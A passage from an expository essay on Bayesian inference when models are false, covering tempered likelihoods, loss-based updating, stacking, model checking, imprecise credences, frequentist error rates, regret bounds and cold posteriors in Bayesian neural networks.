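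Over 30 runs, the program did very well with the first kind of data. With the second kind, it assigned most of the probability to models with far too many predictors. Up to about 100 data points, its average squared error was roughly three times that of the best model, and it underestimated how large its errors would be. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 predictors instead of 50. They suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many, though the experiments can't prove this.

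This happens because the program forecasts with an average of many models, which can behave quite differently from any one of them. Models with many predictors give different forecasts at most points, but nearly the same forecast at the easy points, where every predictor is zero. Their average is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere, which matches the actual noise. The average can then get a better logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) than the correct four-predictor model, even though the individual models in it are bad. Bayesian updating favours forecasts with a good logarithmic score, but the squared error depends on the centre of the forecast, which is poor here.

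Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave like this needs further study. Changing the prior mostly didn't help. One standard prior worked quite well, but failed once they increased the share of easy points. Several rival methods also had severe problems with the same data, including cross-validation, which chooses a model by how well it predicts data left out of the fitting. The results therefore aren't a reason to prefer those methods, but they do undermine the common belief that Bayesian updating with a false model will at least settle quickly on the best approximation.

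### Close to the truth but bad for decisions

Even a posterior that concentrates on the closest hypothesis may lead to bad decisions, because the divergence measures closeness by the logarithmic score, and people often care about something else. Suppose a homeowner considers two hypotheses about the yearly risk of floods:

| | No flood | Minor flood | Severe flood | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
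| Truth | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.037 |
| Hypothesis B | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0.076 |

Hypothesis A is closer, so with enough records she will become practically certain of it. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs $1,000 a year and pays $300,000 after a severe flood. Its true average payout is $3,000 a year. Someone who believes A will value it at $30 and turn it down, while someone who believes B will rightly buy it. Gelman and Shalizi argue more generally that the closest hypotheses may not give accurate values for the quantities a scientist cares about, or even the best predictions.

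The logarithmic score also makes the closest hypothesis sensitive to rare, extreme data. Suppose the people in a survey are about 170 cm tall, but a clerk adds a zero to one height in a hundred. The bell curve closest to the recorded heights is centred on 185 cm, taller than most of the people. A bell curve centred on 170 cm with a realistic width would give the occasional 1,700 cm so little probability that its average score would be terrible. Jewson writes that removing one outlier or slightly changing how a model treats extremes can lead to very different conclusions.

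### Giving the data less weight

One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power *w* below 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Zhu and colleagues derived the same formula from a penalty for changing one's mind, but here the purpose is to avoid overconfidence. For the hospital, a power of 1/4 doubles the width of the intervals, so they contain the true mean 95% of the time. Jewson notes that with several unknown quantities, a single power generally won't correct all the intervals.

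In the hospital's case, an analyst can choose the power by comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes, which goes through the data in order and tests each candidate power by predicting the next observation. It calculates the expected score of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, rather than the score of the averaged forecast, so bad models can't look good by being averaged together. In their regressions, SafeBayes chose powers well below 1 (about 0.4 in one example). It did far better than ordinary updating when the noise varied and only slightly worse when the model was correct. They also tried a Bayesian method, choosing the power that made the data most probable, but it failed.

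A person who raises the likelihood to a power below 1 has coherent credences at every moment. If the power is fixed, she also reaches the same result whether she takes in her data one at a time or all together. But she violates conditionalization. If she holds ordinary conditional credences and plans to respond to evidence more weakly than they require, Lewis's bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. A Bayesian can sometimes reinterpret her update as conditionalizing on a different claim. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson obtained a similar kind of posterior by conditionalizing on the claim that ideal data would lie near the observed data, instead of on the observed data.

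Lowering the power doesn't solve Clara's problem, though. With a power of 1/4, her odds are still about 25,000 to 1 after 5,050 heads. If one hypothesis is closest to the truth, updating with a fixed power eventually makes a person certain of it, as ordinary updating does. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a different rule. After each observation, a person's new credences are a weighted average of the old credences and the Bayesian posterior, and the weight on the posterior shrinks over time, for example to 1/*n* at the *n*th observation. They prove that the person's forecasts approach those of the *mixture* of hypotheses closest to the truth. For Clara this is an equal mixture of 40% and 60%, so her forecast for heads approaches the correct 50%.

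In another of their examples, someone studies how diet and sleep affect health and wrongly assumes that diet has no influence on sleep. Every hypothesis in the model treats the two as independent, so a Bayesian never learns that they are related. A mixture of such hypotheses can represent the relation, and the slow learner finds it.

This rule breaks more Bayesian norms than a fixed power does, since the result can also depend on the order and grouping of the data. It is also worse for some purposes. Suppose a signal appears two thirds of the time, but a person considers only two states of the world, one in which it would appear 90% of the time and another in which it would appear 10% of the time. If the first state is the actual one, a Bayesian will become certain of it despite having the wrong figure for how often the signal appears. The slow learner will come to give the signal its correct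 probability, but in the long run will never be more than about 71% confident of the right state. Whether the rule beats Bayesian updating therefore depends on whether the person wants to predict the signal or identify the state.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

The researcher with the misrecorded heights wants to know a typical height, and has no interest in modelling the clerk's mistakes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let people in her position update without a likelihood. She chooses a loss, which measures how badly each possible answer fits the data, and then looks for the distribution over answers that minimizes

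(expected loss) + (divergence from the prior).

The solution is to multiply the prior by *e* to the power of minus the loss, and rescale. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, this is ordinary conditionalization. If she uses the distance between each recorded height and the proposed answer as the loss, the posterior concentrates on the median, which stays close to 170 cm despite the clerk.

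But a loss has no natural scale. If the researcher measures the distances in millimetres instead of centimetres, every loss is ten times as large and the posterior becomes much narrower, although the data are the same. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) gives an example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The posterior is centred roughly on the best straight line, but its width depends on the weight given to the loss and doesn't correspond to the real noise. The researcher has to choose this weight by some further method, just as she had to choose a power for the likelihood.

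Statisticians disagree about whether the result still represents beliefs. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that, once the weight is properly calibrated, people who update this way must be ready to bet at the odds their posterior implies, like any other Bayesian. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss amounts to a log-likelihood. For that to be true, *e* to the power of minus the weighted loss, added up over all possible data, must give a finite total that is the same for every answer.

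The distance loss passes the test if heights can be any number. It corresponds to a model in which the distribution of errors has a sharp peak and long tails, so the researcher was conditionalizing after all. But if she caps the loss at 20 cm, a height of 1,700 cm counts no more against an answer than one 20 cm away from it. The total is then infinite, and no likelihood gives the same posterior.

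According to McAlinn and Takanashi, the numbers in such a posterior are weights in a rule for choosing answers at random, and the prior is only a default that the rule departs from. Some Bayesian norms still hold, since the weights satisfy the probability axioms and updating in stages gives the same result as updating all at once. But a Bayesian can normally compare two models by how probable the data are under each, and here the corresponding figures can change while the posteriors stay the same. Two analysts with identical posteriors could therefore report opposite verdicts on which model the data favour. The rule also conflicts with maximizing expected utility, because choosing at random can never have higher expected utility than picking the best answer.

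McAlinn and Takanashi have the stronger argument. Calibrating the weight can make the intervals right more often, but it doesn't supply the missing credences about the data, and conditionalization is a rule about those credences. Lewis's bookmaker also has nothing to exploit, because the researcher never had a credence in "1,700 cm, supposing that the typical height is 170 cm" and so can't have planned to depart from it.

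### Combining forecasts

Clara could also keep both hypotheses and stop asking which is true. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability, which is how she arrived at 60%. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider this method flawed when the true process isn't among the candidates. They recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast score best on data left out of the fitting. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, stacking gives the 60% hypothesis a weight of 52.5% and the other hypothesis 47.5%, so Clara forecasts heads with a probability of 50.5%.

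Her forecasts are coherent, because a weighted average of probability functions is also a probability function. But she isn't 52.5% confident that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, because the weights don't measure her confidence in the hypotheses. She also didn't get them by conditionalizing. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) also judges uncertainty by the quality of predictions, for models with unknown physical quantities. It does so because the ordinary posterior concentrates on particular values of those quantities even when the form of the model is wrong.

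Stacking has a partly Bayesian defence. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that with enough data, stacking approaches the choice that minimizes expected loss under the posterior, provided that a true model exists, even if it isn't one of the candidates. The argument doesn't apply when nobody can specify a true model, though people have used stacking successfully in such cases.

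### Checking the model against simulated data

All these repairs are meant to limit the damage from using a false model. Box thought statisticians should also look for ways a model fails. Gelman and Shalizi describe how to do this with a posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many new datasets, and sees whether the real data look like the simulated ones.

For the hospital, each simulation would produce 100 daily counts. Their variance would usually be near 25 and hardly ever above 40, while the real variance is about 100, so the analyst would see that admissions vary too much for a Poisson model. The check works for Clara too. Simulations from the hypothesis she is practically certain of would give about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49, and she saw 5,050. Her odds of 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 compare the hypothesis with only one rival, so she can't tell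 from them that both are wrong.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's research on how income affects voting in the United States. The first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that the difference between rich and poor voters was the same everywhere. Graphs of the data and the fitted curves showed that this was false. When the researchers let the difference vary, they found it was much larger in poor states like Mississippi than in rich ones like Connecticut. They had to expand the model again after the 2008 election. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

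The researchers conditionalized within each model, but the first model's conditional credences did not lead them to the second. They rejected the first model before they had an alternative. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to Karl Popper's account of science, in which scientists deduce consequences from a theory and give it up if those consequences turn out to be false. Although Gelman is a leading Bayesian statistician, he and Shalizi deny that Bayesian inference is a complete account of learning from data, which makes theirs the most direct challenge to the exclusivity thesis in this debate. They credit much of the idea to Jaynes, who emphasized how much people learn when a model fails.

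Statisticians disagree about how powerful these checks are and how best to carry them out. The checks also require judgement, because with enough data any model fails some check, and the analyst must decide which failures matter for the question.

### Could a wide enough prior include the truth?

A strong Bayesian can reply that the fault in all these examples lies with the hypotheses, not the updating. If Clara had given some credence to every possible bias, she would have learned that the coin is close to fair. The hospital's analyst could have added an unknown quantity for the extra variance, and Grünwald and van Ommen's program could have allowed the noise to vary. On this view, people should start with a prior wide enough to include the truth and conditionalize on the evidence, and any failure comes from a prior that was too narrow.

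This is correct about the examples and is often good advice. Gelman and Shalizi themselves prefer to combine rival models into a larger one that includes both. But we can easily state each of these remedies only because we already know what was wrong. An analyst who has never thought about icy roads has no particular reason to add that unknown quantity until a check shows that the counts vary too much.

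Making the prior wide enough for every problem is much harder. Grünwald and van Ommen could have been sure of avoiding the trouble in their regressions only by allowing the noise to be any mixture of bell curves, with as many components as necessary, which they consider impractical. Even very flexible models usually assume, for example, that observations are independent once certain facts are known. Gelman and Shalizi think that a prior covering every model compatible with what we know would be impossible to work with or interpret. Adding a catch-all hypothesis doesn't help much, since nobody can say how probable it makes the data. Freedman also showed that even a prior that covers the truth can lead to a false conclusion.

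The strong Bayesian could say that the wide prior is an ideal, and that real analysts should come as close to it as they can. But this makes the arguments for conditionalization less relevant to what analysts do, because those arguments concern a person's own credences. Clara is certain that one of her two hypotheses is true, so she should expect conditionalization to make her most accurate. Her expectation is wrong only because her certainty is misplaced. An analyst who uses a Poisson model for convenience has no such certainty. As Gelman and Shalizi observe, most statisticians give their models a prior credence of 0, not 1. The probabilities in the analyst's software aren't her credences, so a theorem about how to revise her credences doesn't establish what she should do with those probabilities.

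### Doubting the model while using it

People can also use a model while keeping some doubt about it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, start from axioms that characterize a Bayesian who fully believes a stated account of how the evidence arises. One of these axioms requires that only the *ratios* between likelihoods matter, so that making a signal equally rarer in every case has no effect on what a person concludes from it. They drop this axiom and keep the rest. They prove that the person must then act like a Bayesian who uses the likelihood

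τ × (stated likelihood) + (1 − τ) × (likelihood under an alternative account),

where τ, between 0 and 1, is the person's trust in the stated account.

Suppose the doctor is 90% confident in the manufacturer's figures for her screening test. According to those figures, the test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 9% of healthy ones. If they are wrong, she thinks the test is faulty and comes back positive half the time for everyone. Her likelihood of a positive result is then 0.86 for a sick patient and 0.131 for a healthy one. A positive result therefore raises her credence that the patient is sick from 1% to 6.2%, instead of the 9.2% she would reach if she were certain of the figures. It also lowers her confidence in the figures from 90% to about 64%.

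Now suppose the test shows a rare marker that, according to the manufacturer, appears in 0.9% of sick patients and 0.09% of healthy ones. The ratio is still ten, so a doctor who trusts the test completely would again put the probability of disease at 9.2%. But if a faulty test would show the marker half the time, the doubtful doctor will conclude that the test is almost certainly faulty, and her credence in disease will hardly rise above 1%. Noor and Yang compare this to an email in which a colleague asks for money. The request is so unlikely, whatever the colleague's situation, that the reader suspects a scam.

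This is an attractive way to be cautious, and unlike the other repairs it keeps both coherence and conditionalization. It supports the strong Bayesian's claim that some apparently un-Bayesian behaviour is Bayesian updating on a larger hypothesis space. But the doctor had to specify a definite alternative hypothesis, that the test comes back positive half the time. If the test is faulty in some other way, her larger model is also misspecified, and Berk's theorem applies to it as it did to the manufacturer's figures.

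## Other standards of good reasoning

To stay within the Bayesian norms, the doctor who doubted her screening test had to make up two numbers, 90% for her trust in the manufacturer and 50% for how often a faulty test comes back positive. Other theories of reasoning don't require her to make up these numbers, or they use a standard other than coherence. If one of these theories has as good a defence as the Bayesian one, Bayesian inference isn't the only rational way to reason, even if nothing is wrong with it.

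### Sets of priors

Marta has a bent coin whose chance of landing heads could, for all she knows, be anything from 10% to 90%. Most Bayesians would ask her for a single credence in heads. Peter Walley, a statistician who worked out a detailed alternative in 1991, would let her have an imprecise credence, a set of probability functions whose values for heads range from 0.1 to 0.9. Joyce, who devised the accuracy argument for probabilism, also defends such credences. Every function in Marta's set obeys the axioms of probability, and when she learns something she conditionalizes all of them. An ordinary Bayesian's set has one member, so this theory generalizes the Bayesian norms and drops only the requirement of a single number.

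The economist Itzhak Gilboa thinks that requiring everyone to have a prior can make people less rational. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), he calls behaviour irrational if an analysis of it would embarrass the person, provided the analysis uses no new facts and no reasoning beyond their abilities. By this test, it isn't irrational to play imperfect chess. Suppose you pass a poster for a talk called "Arbodytes and Cyclophines" and have to say how probable it is that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines. The talk could be about microbes or an ancient civilization. You could make up a number, such as 54%, or estimate a probability for each university department and each possible answer, which would mean making up more numbers. The principle of indifference suggests 50%, but it seems to suggest the same for "all Cyclophines are Arbodytes" and for "no Arbodytes are Cyclophines". Gilboa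 expects that many people would be more comfortable with weaker axioms than with such a number. He accepts conditionalization for anyone who has a prior, and objects only to the claim that everyone must have one.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice, using urns of coloured balls, that also supports imprecise credences. Many people in Marta's position would rather bet on the fair coin than on the bent one, whether the prize is for heads or for tails. No single credence fits both preferences, since the bent coin would have to be less than 50% likely to land heads and less than 50% likely to land tails. Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that fits both. Marta judges each bet by the lowest expected value that any credence in her set gives it. A $100 prize is then worth $50 to her on either side of the fair coin, but only $10 on either side of the bent one.

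A Bayesian can answer that the edges of a set are as arbitrary as a single number, since Marta's set could as easily stop at 0.11 as at 0.1. She can't avoid the problem by making the set as wide as possible, because then she would never learn. If a doctor's prior for a disease ranges from 1% to 50%, a positive screening result moves the range to between 9.2% and 91%. But if the doctor's prior includes every value between 0 and 1, so does the posterior, whatever the test shows. So Marta has to exclude some priors, and she may have no better reason for excluding them than for picking one.

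### Dilation and missed gains

An imprecise credence can also become vaguer when evidence comes in, which philosophers call dilation. Marta tosses both coins and covers them. Her credence that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 50%. A friend looks and truthfully tells her that the two coins match. If *b* is the probability of heads on the bent coin according to one of her functions, that function now gives

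Cr(fair coin heads | match) = 0.5*b* / [0.5*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*)] = *b*.

Her credence about the *fair* coin therefore widens to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the friend had said that the coins differ, the result would have been 1 − *b*, which has the same range.

Before the report, she would have accepted a bet that wins $15 if the fair coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails, because its expected value was $2.50. After either report, its lowest expected value is −$7.50, so she turns it down. Judged by her beliefs before the report, she would do better to pay her friend to keep quiet. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ordinary Bayesian who maximizes expected value never has a reason like this to avoid free information.

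Joyce replies that the report connects the fair coin to the bent one. Once Marta learns that they match, she knows that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the bent one did, and she never had a precise opinion about the bent one. This explains why her credence about the fair coin spreads. It is less clear why she should act on the wider range, when she knew in advance that either report would produce it.

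Elga argued in 2010 that people with imprecise credences will also pass up sure gains. Suppose someone offers Marta a bet that loses $10 if the bent coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. Whatever she decides, they immediately offer her the reverse bet. Together the bets are certain to earn her $5, but each has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, so she refuses both, a choice dominated by accepting both. An ordinary Bayesian wouldn't refuse both, because the first bet has positive expected value for anyone whose credence in heads is below 60%, and the second for anyone whose credence is above 40%.

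Marta could avoid the problem by accepting the second bet because she had turned down the first. Elga objects that the first bet is over by then and has no bearing on whether the second is a good one. The same objection applied to the policy of Lena, who couldn't rank two careers, of remembering what she had turned down. This is a real but modest drawback. If Marta plans both choices together, every function in her set values the pair at $5, so she will take it. The problem arises only when she values the bets one at a time. The Dutch book argument also ran into difficulties over whether people must value a set of bets by adding up their separate values.

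### Error rates over repeated use

In another of Gilboa's examples, a juror votes to acquit a murder suspect because the prosecution hasn't proved its case, then goes home and forbids his daughter to go out with the man. Gilboa sees no inconsistency. He thinks Bayesian methods suit private decisions, where hunches are welcome, while frequentist methods are for claims that a whole society can accept even though its members have different priors. The frequentist in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on an internet forum, describes frequentism as taking an algorithm that seems like a sensible way to think and working out what guarantees it has, usually about its error rates.

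In 1997 the statisticians James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov devised a problem in which this standard and the Bayesian one pull apart. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, give a simpler version, which we can put in medical terms. A researcher has 1,000 patients, each described by 100,000 measurements, and wants to know what share of them carry a virus. Testing is expensive, so for each patient she tosses a biased coin to decide whether to test. She sets the bias by a formula based on the measurements, so she knows every patient's chance of a test. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two such chances, and that the results come out as expected:

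| | 90% chance of a test | 10% chance of a test | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Carriers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Patients she tests | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Carriers she finds | 360 | 10 | 370 |

Among the patients she tests, 74% carry the virus, but the true figure is 50%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics, corrects for this by counting each carrier she finds as 1 divided by that patient's chance of being tested. It gives 360/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 500 carriers, which is correct.

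If patients had only two possible chances of being tested, a Bayesian would naturally look at the two groups separately and also get 50%. But the formula may be so complicated that hardly any two patients have the same chance. Because the chances are known, they multiply the likelihood of every hypothesis by the same number and cancel out of Bayes' theorem, just as the stopping plans did for the two medical researchers. If a Bayesian's prior treats the patients' risks as unrelated to their chances of being tested, her posterior will be the same whatever those chances were. If that prior lets every patient's risk vary freely, her estimate will stay close to where it started. If it ties the risks to a common average, she will get about 74%.

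Robins and Ritov proved that, however large the sample, no estimate that ignores the testing chances is guaranteed to come close to the truth for every way the risks might depend on the measurements. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which uses those chances, does have such a guarantee. With 100,000 patients, each with at least a 10% chance of a test, it will be within 4.3 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) points out that researchers who run randomized trials also know the probabilities of treatment, because they set them themselves.

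### The Bayesian replies

The economist Christopher Sims answered that a Bayesian can use the testing chances too. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) describes his proposal, in which the Bayesian sorts the patients into groups with similar testing chances and estimates a separate rate for each group. Robins and Wasserman agree that such methods work, but call them "frequentist pursuit" because the Bayesian chooses her prior to copy the frequentist's answer.

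This seems unfair to Sims. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) shows that a prior that ignores how the data came to be missing often amounts to near certainty that the selection caused no bias. For example, if someone treats the risks of 100,000 patients as independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, she is practically certain that the half more likely to get a test has an average risk within one percentage point of the other half's. Few people would hold that opinion if they noticed that their prior implied it. So a Bayesian has reasons of her own to let risk depend on the chance of a test.

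Ritov (2025) objects in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* that, in problems with very many unknowns, Bayesians often need one prior to estimate one quantity well and a different prior to estimate another from the same data. If a prior represented someone's beliefs about the population, it wouldn't depend on which quantity they wanted to estimate.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) defends a way to keep the original prior. The Bayesian computes her posterior, uses it with the known testing chances to predict new samples, and works out the population average from those samples. The result is nearly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The post concedes that connecting the model to the population requires information from outside the Bayesian model, and that the frequentist solution is far easier to find.

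But good error rates aren't enough for good reasoning. Datta and Polson retell a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu about a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing one. He plans to weigh Sambo, a typical elephant, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on random selection, with a 99% chance of picking Sambo and the other 1% shared equally among the rest. If they pick Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's own weight. If they pick Jumbo, the biggest, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The errors would average out over endless repetitions, but the owner will only weigh one elephant.

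Even without such extreme chances, the estimator can be erratic. In Datta and Polson's simulations, a simple Bayesian estimate had between an eighth and a third of the estimator's average squared error when the testing chances were unrelated to the outcomes, but it was biased when they were related, as the 74% was. The better method therefore depends on whether one wants protection against the worst case or accuracy in the cases one expects. Frequentists who insist on worst-case protection reject the Bayesian view that only the prior and the likelihood matter once the data are in.

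### Regret

Some guarantees hold without any assumption about how the data arise, and one of them favours Bayesian methods. Suppose N forecasters each give a probability of rain every day. A Bayesian mixture uses the weighted average of their probabilities as its own forecast, starting with equal weights and updating them by Bayes' theorem after each day's weather. The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Regret is the mixture's total log loss minus that of the best forecaster in hindsight.

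Let P₁, …, P_N be the probabilities that the forecasters gave to the whole sequence of weather, each found by multiplying together a forecaster's daily probabilities for what happened. The mixture's own daily probabilities multiply to

M = (P₁ + … + P_N) / N.

None of the terms is negative, so M is at least the largest of them divided by N. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the best forecaster + ln N.

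With 1,000 forecasters, the regret can't exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9, whether they forecast for ten days or ten million. No other method can guarantee a lower limit in general. If 1,024 forecasters are each certain of a different sequence of ten coin tosses, any method must give at least one of those sequences a probability of 1/1,024 or lower. If that sequence occurs, the method's regret is at least ln 1,024.

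The proof doesn't assume that any of the forecasters is right or that the weights are anyone's credences. So an analyst who thinks all her models are false has a reason to combine them by Bayes' theorem, though the arguments about her own credences gave her none. The prior also matters less than usual. If a forecaster starts with a weight of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the limit on regret relative to that forecaster rises only from 6.9 to 13.8.

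But the guarantee is of little use if every forecaster on the list is poor. Clara, who considered only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads for a fair coin, can have a log loss at most 0.69 higher than that of the better of her two hypotheses. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, that hypothesis has a log loss about 184 higher than that of someone who said 50% every time.

The guarantee also depends on the log loss. Suppose a forecast's loss is instead the probability it gave to the outcome that didn't happen. One forecaster is always certain of rain, and the other is always certain of dry weather. After each day, we multiply each forecaster's weight by *e* to the power of −η × loss, then rescale the weights. The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights respond. With the log loss and an η of 1, this update is Bayes' theorem. With the new loss, an η of 1 is much too high. If rain and dry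 weather alternate for 10,000 days, the mixture keeps shifting towards whichever forecaster was right yesterday, and its total loss is about 1,155 higher than either forecaster's. With an η of about 0.024, the excess is only 29, and it can't be more than 59 whatever the weather over those 10,000 days.

The learning rate plays the same role as the power to which some statisticians raise the likelihood when their model is false. Ritov mentions a method for averaging regression models. Its guarantee about squared error holds only if the weights respond to the data at most half as strongly as Bayes' theorem requires. A Bayesian can reply that people should update as usual and consider losses only when they act. That's good advice if one of the hypotheses is true, but otherwise a low log loss can still lead to bad decisions, as it did for the homeowner who turned down flood insurance. So anyone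 who judges methods by their regret will use Bayes' theorem for some purposes and change it for others.

### Reaching the truth in the limit

Formal learning theorists judge a method by whether it will eventually settle on the right answer, whatever the evidence turns out to be, rather than by how well it forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) begins with an ornithologist who says that all ravens are black until a raven of another colour turns up. Whatever she observes, she will settle on the right answer, though she may never know that she has it. A sceptic who refuses to generalize will never give the right answer if all ravens are black.

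Sam, who expected the ravens to turn white after the first hundred, can still meet this standard, because he will give up his hypothesis if raven 101 is black and can still reach the truth. But learning theorists also compare how often methods change their answer. Suppose the ravens are either all black or black up to some point and white from then on. Someone who says "all black" until a white raven appears will change her mind at most once. If raven 101 is black, Sam changes his mind then, and he will have to change it again if raven 151 is white. According to a theorem in the same entry, methods that minimize the maximum number of changes never adopt any hypothesis except the simplest one that fits the evidence. Simplicity here depends on which observations could establish each hypothesis, so redefining the colour words doesn't change which hypothesis is simplest.

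This gives a reason to criticize Sam that coherence didn't provide, but a limited one. It depends on which sequences of ravens are possible and on whether a person minds changing their opinion. Like the convergence theorems, it also sets no limit on how long a person may take to reach the truth.

A Bayesian with a suitable prior can often meet the standard of reliability. Earman conjectured that if any method reliably solves a problem, some method that updates by conditionalization does too. Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for cases with only two kinds of evidence, such as black and white ravens, but the general question is still open. For people who aren't logically omniscient, however, Bayesian standards can conflict with reliability. Bayesians must drop a hypothesis as soon as the evidence contradicts it. Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte showed in 1995 that this requirement can prevent such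 people from ever assessing some theories reliably. They may do better to wait for more data, which can make a contradiction easier to detect.

### No universal rules

The philosopher of science John Norton denies that any set of rules suits all inductive reasoning. In *Why Not Bayes*, he argues that a logic of induction has to favour some logically possible futures over others, or we could learn nothing about the future from it. It therefore works only where the facts are favourable, and no single fact is favourable everywhere. He calls Bayesian analysis a "wonderful instrument" where background facts supply the probabilities, for instance when a physical theory gives the chances.

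Norton thinks that without such facts, we can use probabilities to reach conclusions that nothing supports. For example, Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all. He argued that only one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so if we spread our credence roughly evenly over them, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Norton finds it absurd to draw such a strong conclusion from so little knowledge.

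In puzzles like the cube factory, spreading credence evenly over lengths conflicts with spreading it evenly over volumes. Norton keeps the principle of indifference, which most people blame for the conflict, and gives up the rule that probabilities of exclusive alternatives add. In complete ignorance, he says, every claim that is neither certain nor impossible has the same degree of support, including "A or B" when A and B exclude each other. Unlike Walley, he therefore rejects a Bayesian norm outright. He thinks that sets of probability functions only imitate a different logic, and that they fail altogether where no probabilities can be defined.

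Norton also dismisses every proof that credences must be probabilities, because the premises of a valid argument are at least as strong as its conclusion. This can't be a decisive objection, since it applies to every valid argument, including good ones. But it does give us reason to examine particular premises, such as Cox's assumption that a single number measures plausibility.

A Bayesian can accept much of what Norton says about facts. As with Ruth and Sam, the prior favours one future over another, not the axioms, and choosing a good prior takes knowledge of the facts. The remaining disagreement is about whether the axioms hold in complete ignorance. Suppose one ticket pays if the factory's next cube has a side longer than 1 cm, and another pays only if the side is longer than 1.9 cm. The first wins whenever the second does and sometimes when it doesn't, so anyone should prefer it, although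 on Norton's view the evidence supports both claims equally. He could reply that he is describing support, not advising gamblers, but then anyone choosing between the tickets needs something besides Norton's degrees of support.

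## AI systems that rely on probabilistic inference

Some AI systems use Bayesian inference by design. Their engineers choose a set of hypotheses and a prior, and a program computes the posterior or something close to it. Engineers train other systems, including the language models behind chatbots, mainly to predict what comes next in a text. Nobody programs Bayes' theorem into a language model, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a very good predictor to behave somewhat like a Bayesian. Priors, computation and false hypotheses can cause errors in both kinds of system, and experiments on these systems help to separate the causes.

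### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph contains a cat. In ordinary training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable, ending with a single setting of the weights. But many settings may fit the training photographs about equally well and still give different probabilities for a new one.

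A Bayesian neural network keeps all these settings. Each setting *w* is a hypothesis with a prior, and its likelihood is the probability it gives to the labels in the training data D. The forecast for a new picture x averages over the settings:

P(cat | x, D) = sum over all w of P(cat | x, w) × P(w | D).

Suppose that only two settings of a network's parameters have non-negligible posterior probabilities, 70% and 30%, and that they give "cat" probabilities of 95% and 15% for a picture. A network that used only the more probable setting would be 95% confident that the picture shows a cat. The weighted average is 71%, which better reflects how much uncertainty remains after training.

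Real networks can have millions of continuous weights, so the sum becomes an integral over millions of dimensions. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so engineers approximate it with Monte Carlo or variational methods. A popular variational method gives each weight its own bell curve and treats the weights as independent. A simpler method, the deep ensemble, trains several ordinary networks from different starting points and averages their predictions.

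### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that Bayesian neural networks often predict better if they depart from Bayes' theorem. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaled it. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower one gives a "cold" posterior. At a temperature of 1/10, odds of 2 to 1 between two settings of the network's weights become 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. This is equivalent to counting each training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

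For a network that sorts small photographs into categories, averaging predictions over the ordinary posterior gave worse results than a single network trained in the usual way. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better results, and even at 0.0001 the average beat the single network. A network that judged whether film reviews were positive predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier successes with Bayesian neural networks had relied on cold posteriors (those with temperatures below 1), in two cases by accident.

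The better results at temperatures below 1 were awkward for Bayesians, because a temperature of 1 should be best if the prior and likelihood are right. Grünwald and van Ommen had found the opposite in regression, where a false model did better when it gave the data less weight. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use more accurate approximations could be if the true posterior was poor.

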